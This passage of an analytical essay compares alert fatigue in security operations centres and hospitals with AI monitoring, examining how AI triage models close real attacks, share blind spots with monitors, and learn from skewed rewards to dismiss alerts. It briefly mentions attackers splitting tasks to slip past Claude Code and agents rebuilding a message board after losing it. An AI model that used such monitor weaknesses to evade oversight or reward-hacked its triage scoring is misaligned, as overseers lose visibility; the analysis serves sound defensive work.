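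The 99% in the title comes from one interviewee, a lead analyst, who said "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Survey respondents' estimates varied widely. One said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. Later writers have still treated the 99% as a measurement. *CORTEX*, for instance, cites the study for false-positive rates "approaching 99%".

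Interviewees also used "false positive" both for alerts where the tool was wrong and for alerts where it had correctly detected something legitimate. They said the second kind, which they called benign triggers (another name for benign positives), was more common. For example, one rule detects outdated versions of Java, a programming platform, because they have known security holes. Many companies knowingly keep an old version, so the alert is correct every time and nobody acts on it. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers, though they base this on analysts' impressions, not a count.

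If they are right, a better detector would not help much, because even a perfect one would still flag the old Java. The analyst needs to know which computers the company has decided to leave alone. In one case, analysts investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. At another centre, a flood of strange traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. In both cases the missing fact was about the business, and no amount of training on past attacks would have given it to the detector.

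Some detectors need fixing. One customer sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name, which is also a database command for deleting data, so every sale set off a database attack alarm. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, presumably because real attackers use the same words. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that attributes much of analysts' unnecessary work to unspecific rules and describes software for sorting the resulting alerts as an "end of pipe" solution.

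The study's sample is small. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, and most of the centres were British. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, an earlier study based on 18 interviews, found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. Benign triggers could explain the disagreement, since analysts who think a tool is working may not call its alerts false, even when there are far too many.

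### Counting the alerts at one centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, recorded between 2018 and 2022. They also worked out the causes of the 14.4 million alerts recorded since December 2020.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
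|---|---|---|
| Attack that succeeded | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

Nearly all the failed attacks were scans, in which a program tries many computers in search of a way in. The benign triggers included 2.7 million alerts set off by outside firms the centre had hired to test its defences. Another 2.6 million were unrelated to attacks and mostly reported failures in the centre's own logging software. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up as a test and not documented.

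The 0.01% is less reliable than it looks, because the 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks and one attack produced 1,101 of them. Without that attack, the share would have been about one in a million. The unknown alerts may also include attacks that nobody noticed.

That attack began at 3:42 a.m. on 10 November 2021, when someone got into a database through an account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, after the attacker had started using the compromised computer to scan others. The computer kept setting off alerts all night, while the average computer there set off 0.14 alerts in four hours. An analyst noticed at 7:11 a.m. and cut the computer off. Attacks at this centre mostly began outside working hours, but staff discovered most of them during the working day, especially between 8 and 10 a.m.

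The centre had nine staff. Its router automatically blocked the source of about 45% of the alerts, which left nearly 14,000 a day. If all nine had read alerts for six hours every day, they would have had 14 seconds for each alert.

Despite their number, the network alerts missed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, including thefts of data and a small phishing campaign. Sorting the alerts perfectly would not have caught these four. Account owners reported two of them, and other people or tools found the rest.

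These results come from one research network, which is unusually open to outsiders and probably attracts more scans than a bank's network would. The alerts also came from only one kind of tool, so the centre's total number of alerts was higher.

### Where "4,484 alerts a day" comes from

The most commonly cited figures on alert overload are that security teams receive 4,484 alerts a day and ignore 67% of them. Both come from a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells software meant to solve this problem. Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, reports a survey in which 28% of alerts were never addressed.

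A vendor's interest in the result doesn't make its survey wrong, but the gap between 67% and 28% suggests that the answer depends heavily on whom the vendor asks and how. Respondents have to estimate how many alerts they ignore, and few keep a record.

The number of alerts also depends on how the software counts them. At the Illinois centre, a scan of 200 computers produced a single alert. When Yang and colleagues counted each scanned computer separately, the 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million. A team could therefore cut its daily alerts by more than two thirds by counting each scan once, even if activity on its network stayed the same.

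"Ignored" is also ambiguous, because an analyst is right to skip an alert about a scan that the router has already blocked. The share of alerts that a team ignores means little unless we know which alerts they were, and the same is true of the share of permission prompts that users approve. Respondents can't describe alerts they didn't read.

### The Target breach

In late 2013, hackers stole the details of 40 million payment cards from Target, an American retail chain, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. Target's security software had detected the attack while there was still time to stop the theft.

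*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the attack. The attackers entered the network on 12 November, probably with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had put card-stealing software on most of Target's tills. That day they installed a second program to send the stolen data out, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December.

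A detection tool from FireEye raised an urgent alert at each installation. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The data began to leave on 2 December, so staff had about two days after the first FireEye alert to prevent the theft. Target learned of the breach only on 12 December, when the Department of Justice contacted it.

There is little evidence that the case is an example of alert fatigue, though people often cite it as one and *CORTEX* uses it to illustrate the danger of "drowning in noise". The Senate staff wrote only that employees could possibly have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", and they did not say how many alerts Target received. They relied on published reports, and their account of the FireEye alerts comes from a single Bloomberg Businessweek article.

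The known facts point at least as much to a bad decision. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's security centre in Bangalore picked up the alert and escalated it to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target said in March 2014 that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. OpenAI made a similar decision on 27 June when it let its run continue.

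The alert itself may have made the mistake easier. FireEye's software labelled the program "malware.binary", a generic name that gave almost no information about what the program did or why it mattered on that server. An incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts lose respect for a tool that doesn't show why it raised an alert. Two products had also flagged the same server within days. Together, those alerts should have been more convincing than either one alone, but somebody had to connect them.

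False alarms may also have contributed in a way that had nothing to do with tiredness. FireEye's tool could delete malicious files automatically, but Target's staff had not allowed it to. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most centres avoid automatic action because false positives have made them distrust it. A retailer in its busiest weeks has good reason to fear that software will delete something its tills need. But a company that switches off the automatic response depends entirely on someone acting on the alert.

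### Analysts who can't change the rules

Security analysts often burn out. *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, by Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues, links burnout to poor judgments about alerts and high staff turnover. In Cyentia's *Voice of the Analyst Study*, a survey of 160 analysts and managers done with a security company, one in four were dissatisfied with their job. Dissatisfaction was higher among experienced analysts, so people don't seem to get used to the work.

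*Humans Are Dynamic* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) reports on four years in which student researchers worked as security analysts at five centres. They had expected the work to be exciting but found it boring. The first student burned out within a few weeks. He was searching 70 gigabytes of logs a day by hand to find out which computer each alert referred to and who used it. Each search took about ten minutes, and he had 15 or more alerts to trace.

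Analysts who wanted to investigate further often lacked access to the data. Managers counted closed alerts, so analysts had reason to close the easy ones and escalate anything hard. Sundaramurthy and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which managers won't give unskilled analysts more access or freedom, and without these the analysts never meet the problems that would make them skilled.

Sorting alerts also depends on the rules that generate them. At the corporate centre with the three-minute limit, engineers wrote the rules. An analyst who found a bad rule could mute a particular computer's alerts for a few hours and request a change, but the same useless alert could keep coming back until an engineer dealt with it. By contrast, analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues spoke well of alerts from rules they had designed themselves, partly because they knew exactly what had triggered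 those alerts.

None of this proves that analysts would stay longer if they could edit the rules. The researchers didn't compare centres that allow it with centres that don't, and boredom, lack of access and pressure to close alerts all occurred together. Letting analysts edit rules is also risky, because a tired analyst has a motive to silence a noisy rule that occasionally catches something. A mute that expires after a few hours limits the damage.

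Better tools can help without any change to the rules. The students built one that looked up the computer and its user automatically, which cut the ten-minute search to ten seconds. The manager then gave the task to a compliance analyst who wasn't comfortable with it, and the students had to redesign the tool for him.

### What carries over to AI monitoring

In both fields, those being watched adapt. Attackers change their internet addresses, so signatures that rely on them soon stop working. The Illinois centre missed an intruder who mined cryptocurrency on its computers, wrote a rule for that behaviour, and later caught an insider doing the same thing. AI companies also have to keep revising their monitors. The hackers who used Claude Code split their attack into harmless-looking tasks, and OpenAI's agents replaced their message board within days of losing it.

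A security team can reasonably discard most of the attempts its software blocks. A blocked network scan reveals little, since it often comes from an automated program and three quarters of the attacking addresses at Illinois were active on only one day. But a chatbot user whose requests the model refuses is usually a person with an account and a history, as Van Rootselaar was, so an AI company that discarded refused requests would lose some of its best evidence about dangerous users.

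AI companies also lack a shared vocabulary for what they find. Security teams have ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. Yang and colleagues used it to classify reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years, and found that intruders most often got in with real users' login details. Nobody could classify incidents across AI companies this way today, since the companies have no agreed term even for an agent that does something harmful because it misread its permissions.

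Yang and colleagues needed the 227 reports as much as the catalogue, because without a record of which attacks had succeeded, they could not have known which alerts mattered. AI companies have published detailed accounts of only a few incidents, and the public AI Incident Database relies largely on news coverage, which rarely shows what a monitor flagged or why a reviewer closed the case. Even the Illinois records lacked the alert logs for two of the 11 attacks, and the centre kept its detailed connection logs for only two years.

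## Can another AI model do the triage?

The Illinois centre would have needed nearly 400 people on duty, instead of nine, to give each alert ten minutes. An AI model can read an alert in seconds at any hour, so it is an obvious candidate for the initial sorting. OpenAI's layered monitoring already includes such a step.

### The arithmetic of two stages

In a two-stage design, a monitor that uses little compute reads everything and raises flags. A stronger, slower triage model reads only the flagged cases, looks up context, closes those that seem harmless and passes the rest to people. The triage model reads so little that the compute it needs stays manageable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which an activation probe followed by a language model performed nearly as well as the language model alone, while using little more compute than the probe.

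At the invented chatbot company, the monitor raises 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day. Suppose a triage model forwards 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones.

| | People read every alert | Triage model reads them first |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts that reach people | 90 | 81 |
| False alerts that reach people | 10,000 | 200 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 29% |
| Reviewers needed | 280 | 8 |
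| Review cost per real case | $1,120 | $35 |

AI triage loses nine more real cases each day. Together with the ten that the monitor missed, 19 of the day's 100 violations now never reach a human reviewer. The company saves about $98,000 a day in reviewers' time, or $10,900 for each extra case it loses. That saving is well worth it if the lost cases are spam accounts, but not if one of them is a planned shooting.

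The loss may be smaller than it looks. Reviewers who miss rare cases as often as Wolfe's volunteers did would find only 63 of the 90 real alerts in the full queue. With a triage model, nearly one in three of the alerts they review is real, so they should miss a smaller share of the real ones. If they missed fewer than 22% of the 81 real alerts the model passes on, they would find more than 63.

A weak triage model can make detection worse. In this design the model can only remove alerts, so it can dismiss a real violation but can't catch one that the monitor missed. *SilentCall* (2026) tested the design on 10,007 commands by AI agents. The fast classifier flagged every malicious command, along with 16% of the legitimate ones. The smallest triage model then cleared two of the malicious commands.

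*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) avoids part of this problem by sending the language model the cases with the least certain probe scores, instead of those with the highest. The language model can then catch some cases that the probe would have let through. The combination did better than either alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe.

### When both models make the same mistakes

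*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer defences, gives the general rule that the sensitivities of the two stages multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. At the chatbot company, the combined sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the combined false-positive rate is 0.1% × 2%, or 0.002%.

The rule assumes that the two models err independently. If the company measured the 2% on ordinary harmless conversations, it may not hold for the harmless ones the monitor flagged, because one AI model has already misclassified those. A novelist's poisoning scene that trips the monitor may well trip the triage model too. If 20% of the false alerts got through instead of 2%, precision would be about 4% and the company would need 58 reviewers. In the worst case, the triage model also flags every harmless conversation that the monitor flagged, and all 10,000 false alerts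 remain.

Weaknesses in detecting real violations are harder to notice. A triage model with the same weaknesses as the monitor would confirm nearly all of the 90 true alerts, so it would do very well in a test. But if the company used it to check a sample of unflagged conversations, it would miss the same violations the monitor missed.

*Agentic Security* recommends that the second stage come from a different provider, use a different kind of evidence, or check some fact by a fixed rule. It warns that two prompts to the same model are "one detector with extra latency". For a chatbot, different evidence could mean the user's whole history. If a monitor that reads one message at a time flags a poisoning, a triage model that reads the previous forty chapters can recognize it as a scene from a novel.

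### A model that closed real attacks

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested triage models on a simulated company of 200 people, whose computer systems were based on Google's public descriptions of its own. Over a day and a half of simulated activity, the detection software produced 114 alerts, 49 of them false. Each alert went to a Google model, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and details of the people and devices involved. If the model called the alert benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed it.

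| | No triage model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts a day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Closed alerts that showed an attack | – | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert | – | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
| Share of all 73 attacks that reached analysts | 53% | 30% | 37% |

Both models closed about 90% of the false alerts, but they also closed a third to a half of the alerts that showed them an attack. An attack can set off several alerts, so closing one doesn't always hide the attack from the analysts. Even so, 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks had no alerts left in the analysts' queue.

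By these figures, the invented triage model above is unrealistically accurate. Gemini 4, the stronger of the two models, escalated 64% of the alerts that showed an attack and 10% of the false ones. At the chatbot company, that would leave 58 real cases and about 1,000 false alerts, a precision of about 5%.

The experiment included only 39 detected attacks, so Gemini 4's true loss rate could plausibly be from 19% to 46%. The simulated company also suffered about 49 attacks a day, more than any real company of 200 people does. And a model that is poor at recognising stolen logins might still be good at spotting suicidal messages.

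Canale then let the model close an alert only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection software had given the alert a risk score below 0.9. For Flash-Lite, this cut lost attacks from 17 to 11 but raised false alerts to 7.3 a day.

A fuller design worked much better. It had improved detection software and sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, so the model could not close them. Most of the safety came from limiting the model's authority in this way, since 102 of the 127 attacks detected in three simulated runs reached people whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and still reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The perfect score was partly luck, because in three new runs it lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it.

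A model's own confidence is a poor way to decide which of its answers to accept. Canale trained a small open model on past alerts, and it output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so a rule requiring 0.9 didn't reject any of them.

Further training made this model worse on unfamiliar attacks. It earned 1 point for closing a false alert and 0 for sending one to a person. For a real attack, it lost 1 point for closing the alert and earned 0.5 for sending it on. If p is the chance that an alert is real, closing it earns 1 − 2p points on average and sending it on earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. In all six training runs, the share of alerts the model closed for unfamiliar types of attack rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale could not test directly whether the scoring caused this, but it is a likely explanation. At the chatbot company, where the average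 alert has a 0.9% chance of being real, the same scoring would reward a model for closing nearly everything.

### How the investigations failed

Canale's models were given their evidence, whereas an analyst has to decide what to look up. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this skill called ALERT-BENCH. It replays four days of recorded activity from a test network through real security software. An AI agent gets one alert, chooses what to search for in the records, and either closes the alert or escalates it. The test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack.

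Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's work. All five used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts wrongly closed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews its own decision | 115 (51%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, each guided by the last result | 116 (52%) |
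| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then reconsiders | 158 (70%) |

The simplest approach did best, and Chain-of-Verification, which used more than six times as much text per alert, did worst.

One reason is that the agents treated an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. When ReAct's searches all returned nothing, it closed 99% of the attack alerts, compared with 30% when at least one search returned a record. But a search can also return nothing because the agent looked for the wrong address or hour. Most alerts in the test were harmless, so closing an alert after an empty search was usually correct, which makes this flaw easy to overlook.

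Self-review also did more harm than good. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong, usually without finding any new evidence. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The agents also took no more care over closing an alert than over escalating it, although nobody may look at a closed alert again. In four of the five approaches, the agents made fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one.

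ALERT-BENCH also gives a rough measure of shared blind spots. All five approaches missed the same 26 attack alerts, compared with the roughly 9 expected if their errors had been independent. One would expect this overlap from five methods built on one model, though a few alerts may have been hard for anyone.

Two things make these results less alarming. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far behind current models, although Gemini 4 is current and still missed nearly a third of the attacks in Canale's first experiment. Also, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of a web server, and security teams deliberately ignore many such scans.

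### Several agents instead of one

If an agent judges its own work poorly, a company can have another agent judge it. *CORTEX* divides triage among agents with different jobs. One classifies the alert, others collect evidence from the relevant records, and another writes the verdict. If any line of investigation indicates a need to escalate, the system escalates the alert.

On alerts from real companies, *CORTEX* had an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.78 for actionable alerts, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. Its false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with the single agent's 24.9%. It took 152 seconds on a typical alert instead of 45, which hardly matters if the alternative is a queue of several hours. But if 14.2% of the chatbot company's false alerts got through, people would still have 1,420 to read every day. F1 also doesn't show how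 many real attacks the system closed. And *CORTEX* counts alerts with insufficient evidence as non-actionable, which risks repeating the mistake that ALERT-BENCH found with empty searches.

Tsegai and colleagues designed their own system, AIDA, to avoid the failures they had found. An investigating agent gathers evidence and writes a conclusion. A challenger, which sees the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge may then close the alert only if there is positive evidence of harmless activity or the search was thorough enough. AIDA closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3%, and escalated only 12 harmless ones. It cost about 11 cents an alert, so the chatbot company could triage its 10,090 daily alerts for about $1,100 a day, roughly 1% of what people would cost.

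Most of this improvement apparently did not come from the argument between agents. On a smaller set with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone and the full team each caught 50. The challenger and judge mainly reduced the number of harmless alerts escalated, from five to one. The investigator's instructions and its orderly record of evidence, in which an empty search counts as an open question, may matter more than the number of agents.

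Four of AIDA's seven errors were missed attacks other than web scans. The test had only five alerts for such attacks, too few to establish a rate. AIDA missed one of the two alerts in which an attacker gained greater control of a computer. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording with more varied attacks, but both recordings come from the same family of test networks. Results also varied widely with the underlying model. With the smallest Llama model, AIDA caught 5 of 54 attack alerts.

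### Should a model be allowed to close alerts?

Supporters of automatic triage argue that people can't keep up with the number of alerts. For example, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that reads each session of OpenAI's own coding agents after it ends. OpenAI would have needed about 3,700 people reading every day to get through 20 million of the runs the monitor covered in five months, at ten minutes each. For the same reason, Anthropic had Claude review the records from its scan for further incidents.

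They can also point to high test scores. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 security alerts correctly. But half of those alerts were real attacks, so the test included only 50 false ones. GPT-5 made no mistakes on those 50, but its true error rate on false alerts could still be up to about 6%, or 600 of the chatbot company's 10,000 daily alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 attacks but wrongly escalated 4 of the 50 false alerts. At that rate, 800 false alerts would remain each day.

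The other argument for using AI to triage alerts is speed. OpenAI warns in its report on the Hugging Face incident that groups of agents can find and exploit security gaps at "machine speed". The software engineer Boris Tane wants AI agents to respond first to every alert and to page a person only when they are stuck, and he has started a company based on the idea. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, responds that this would put some of the most complex software ever built in control of other software, and he expects strange failures as a result.

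In Canale's simulation, automatic containment was faster than having a person review every alert (a median of 9 minutes instead of 29) and required 6 human reviews a day instead of 76. But it stopped 17 attacks instead of 32, and two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit something harmless.

A company can resolve much of the dispute by separating the power to stop an agent from the power to close an alert. If a model wrongly pauses an agent, someone's work is delayed and a person soon hears about it, whereas nobody complains when a model wrongly closes an alert. OpenAI's plan to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page gives software only the power to stop.

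Critics worry most about that silence. At the chatbot company, the triage model closes 9,809 alerts a day, nine of them real, and the reviewers never see them. They see only that the share of real alerts in their queue has risen from 0.9% to 29%. To them the system seems far better, although it now catches 81% of violations instead of 90%. They would also be pleased with a model that closed half of the real alerts, since 18% of their queue would still be real.

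Critics also fear that people will come to approve whatever the model concludes, as people tend to do with automation that is usually right. A triage model gives the reviewer a finished argument with the evidence already chosen, and checking that argument properly could take as long as starting from scratch. If the eight reviewers agreed with every escalation, the company would act against 200 innocent users a day. Tsegai and colleagues did not test how analysts use AIDA's reports or how often they would overrule it, and neither Canale nor *CORTEX* measured this in real analysts. So the best evidence for automatic triage comes from testing the model without the human reviewers companies plan to pair it with.

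### Checking the closed alerts

The simplest way to address the first worry is to have people read a random sample of closed alerts. To read 100 a day, the chatbot company would need about three more reviewers, who would read 3,000 in a month. They should find about three real cases if the triage model wrongly closes nine a day, and about 14 if it wrongly closes 45 a day. A month's sample would therefore be enough to identify a very poor triage model, but not to distinguish one that wrongly closes nine real cases a day from one that wrongly closes twelve. Reviewers may also miss some of the real cases, which are even rarer among closed alerts than in the original queue.

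The company can find more of them by choosing part of the sample deliberately. A model from another provider could reread all the closed alerts, and people could review the ones where the two models disagree. ALERT-BENCH suggests that disagreement is informative even among methods that share a model. Escalating an alert whenever any of the five approaches did would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, compared with 134 for the best single approach, and would have added at most 143 harmless alerts. The random sample is still necessary, because only it can reveal cases that both models get wrong.

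Neither check finds violations the original monitor missed. To find those, the company also has to sample ordinary traffic. OpenAI lists audits of its current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates its monitors.

To find out whether reviewers merely approve the model's verdicts, the company could mix the sampled closures into the normal queue and hide the verdict until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Reviewers would then have to judge each case for themselves, and the company would learn how often they disagree with the model in both directions. They would work more slowly without the model's summary, but that is manageable with 381 alerts a day instead of 10,090.

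## Which changes make alerts lead to action?

An alerting system can improve by sending staff fewer alerts, helping them respond faster, or reducing harm to the people it is meant to protect. One improvement doesn't guarantee the next, and most hospital studies have measured only one of the three.

### A quieter ward in Boston

The best-known success at cutting alarms is a pilot that Deborah Whalen and colleagues ran on a heart ward at Boston Medical Center. Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* reports that audible alarms fell 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967. Heart-rate alarms fell from 62,793 to 3,970, which accounted for about three quarters of the drop.

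The ward, which had 28 monitored patients, made many changes at once under a 15-step plan described in America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014). Staff widened the heart-rate limits and silenced clinically unimportant alarms. Heart-rate alarms used to reset themselves, but now a nurse had to check and act on each one. According to HealthExec's *Boston Medical Center innovation reduces alarm fatigue*, two nurses could also agree to change a patient's limits with a physician's approval. The San Francisco hospital could have used such a rule for the patient whose device produced 211 alarms an hour for six days.

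Whalen and colleagues had no comparison ward, and in a simple before-and-after comparison, an existing trend can look like an effect. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 English patients, found that the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening. Once the researchers accounted for existing trends, the improvement was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced screening. But an existing trend is unlikely to explain the fall in Boston's alarms, which dropped by 89% within weeks.

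Other hospitals will probably see a smaller drop. The Boston ward started with about 450 audible alarms a day per monitored patient, more than twice the San Francisco rate, so it had more useless ones to remove. When the hospital extended the changes to all its medical and surgical units, alarms fell 60%, from 1 million a week to 400,000, according to Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue*.

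It is less clear whether nurses responded any better. In PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, the hospital's head of clinical engineering says they did because the alarms that still sounded "were all actionable", but he gives no response times. The share of nurses who found the noise acceptable rose from zero to 64%, but that doesn't show that they answered alarms sooner.

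The evidence on safety is weaker still. The ward had no incident reports involving cardiac alarms after the changes, but the pilot lasted only six weeks. If such a ward normally had one serious missed alarm every two years and the changes tripled that rate, it would still have an 84% chance of getting through six weeks without one.

A less successful project suggests that reducing alarms may not change how nurses work. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, an intensive-care unit changed its default alarm limits and trained its nurses. The targeted alarms fell by 24%, but the nurses' attitudes and their handling of alarms did not improve. The drop may have been too small for them to notice.

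### Three alerts meant to save lives

Researchers have come closer to measuring outcomes for alerts in patients' electronic records. Two of the three systems below screen for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment with antibiotics. The third screens for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

| | Epic sepsis model | TREWS sepsis alert | Kidney-injury alert |
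|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Alerts against actual cases of sepsis | Alerts that staff confirmed within three hours against the rest | Patients whose doctors saw the alert against patients whose doctors didn't |
| Sample | 38,455 hospital stays | 6,877 patients with sepsis | 6,030 patients |
| Main result | Missed 67% of cases | 18.7% lower mortality with prompt confirmation | No overall benefit |
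| Shows whether the alert helps patients? | No | Only partly | Yes |

Epic, a medical-records software company, sold its sepsis prediction model to hundreds of American hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospital stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, so its precision was 12%. Alerts in the same number of stays chosen at random would have caught about 460.

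Even the correct alerts were mostly of little use, because only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time. About one alert in 38 therefore concerned a patient with sepsis whose treatment it could have sped up.

The model may also have learned to detect what doctors already suspected. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's success rate fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors order when they suspect an infection. At one large hospital system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

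Epic has since released a better version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four hospital systems. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, its precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. But the threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss most cases. AI companies will probably have the same problem when they buy a monitor or move one from chatbots to agents.

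The researchers also simulated a rule that silenced repeat alerts about a patient for eight hours. The number of alerts fell substantially, but precision, the share of alerts that were correct, stayed low.

### Did TREWS save lives, or did attentive staff?

TREWS, developed by Johns Hopkins University, has much more encouraging results. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied patients at five hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (the 18.7% relative reduction in the table) if a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours.

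Every patient in this comparison had an alert, but staff responded to some alerts faster than others. Staff who respond quickly may do other things better too. Adams and colleagues therefore call the result an association, as Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes. A patient whose alert was answered late may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive on calm days, when 12% die, and 1,000 on overstretched days, when 20% die, and the alert makes no difference to anyone. Staff promptly confirm 80% of alerts on calm days and 40% on overstretched ones. Of the 1,200 patients with prompt confirmation, 176 die, or 14.7%. Of the other 800, 144 die, or 18%. Mortality is therefore 18.5% lower with prompt confirmation, almost exactly the published figure.

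The real hospitals may not have been like this. Adams and colleagues controlled for as much as they could, and some bias may run the other way, because staff probably respond faster to patients who look sicker. But nurses' workload is harder to control for than severity of illness, because medical records mostly omit it.

An AI company would face the same problem if it compared alerts its staff handled quickly with those they handled slowly. The quick ones might have been easier to judge, or might have arrived on a weekday when the right expert was at work.

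Randomisation solves this problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review, describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour when a sepsis alert was used, compared with about 60% without it. Only three of the 11 studies in the review examined what happened to care or patients, rather than accuracy alone.

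The strongest evidence that an alert can save lives comes from a trial called SCREEN. Following the plan in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, researchers randomly assigned 45 wards to start showing sepsis alerts at different times. Until a ward's start date, the software recorded alerts without displaying them. After that, the bedside nurse and a physician both had to acknowledge each alert. In the results, published in 2024, patients were about 15% less likely, after adjustment, to die in hospital within 90 days when their ward could see the alerts.

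### A correct alert that didn't help

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial in the last column of the table. Software at six American hospitals identified patients with kidney injury from a blood test and randomly assigned them to two groups. For half of the patients, a warning popped up whenever a clinician who could prescribe treatment opened the record, while for the other half the software logged the alert without displaying it.

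The alert wrongly identified kidney injury in only 11 of the 6,030 patients, because of laboratory errors. Clinicians also noticed it. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of the patients with visible alerts and 34.8% of the others, and they recorded the diagnosis more often when the alert was visible. Yet 21.3% of the patients with visible alerts died, needed dialysis or got worse within two weeks, compared with 20.9% of those without.

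This is probably because doctors had no good treatment to speed up. The pop-up linked to a list of tests but did not, for example, point out that a patient was taking a drug that harms the kidneys. Better advice may not be enough, though. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 2,208 patients that combined an alert with recommended steps. Care changed, but patients did no better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, though fewer patients got worse.

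At the two non-teaching hospitals in Wilson's trial, 15.6% of patients with alerts died (59 deaths), compared with 8.6% of patients without alerts (33 deaths). The lower rate matched those hospitals' death rate in the two years before the trial, so the rate among patients with alerts was the unusual one.

Wilson and colleagues looked for an explanation but found none. The extra fluids did not account for the deaths, and neither did the number of other alerts clinians were getting, which is evidence against alert fatigue as the cause. They suggest the pop-ups may have distracted doctors from something more important, or prompted them to act when no action was needed. The deaths could also be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the data, and they warn against blaming teaching status. At the other four hospitals,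 slightly fewer patients died with alerts than without.

Sepsis alerts have a better record than kidney alerts, probably because a doctor who learns of sepsis earlier can give antibiotics earlier. Alerts about AI agents are similarly promising because a responder can stop an agent immediately and effectively. Alerts about suicidal users look more like kidney alerts, since a monitor may detect the danger accurately, but nobody has shown that a helpline banner prevents deaths.

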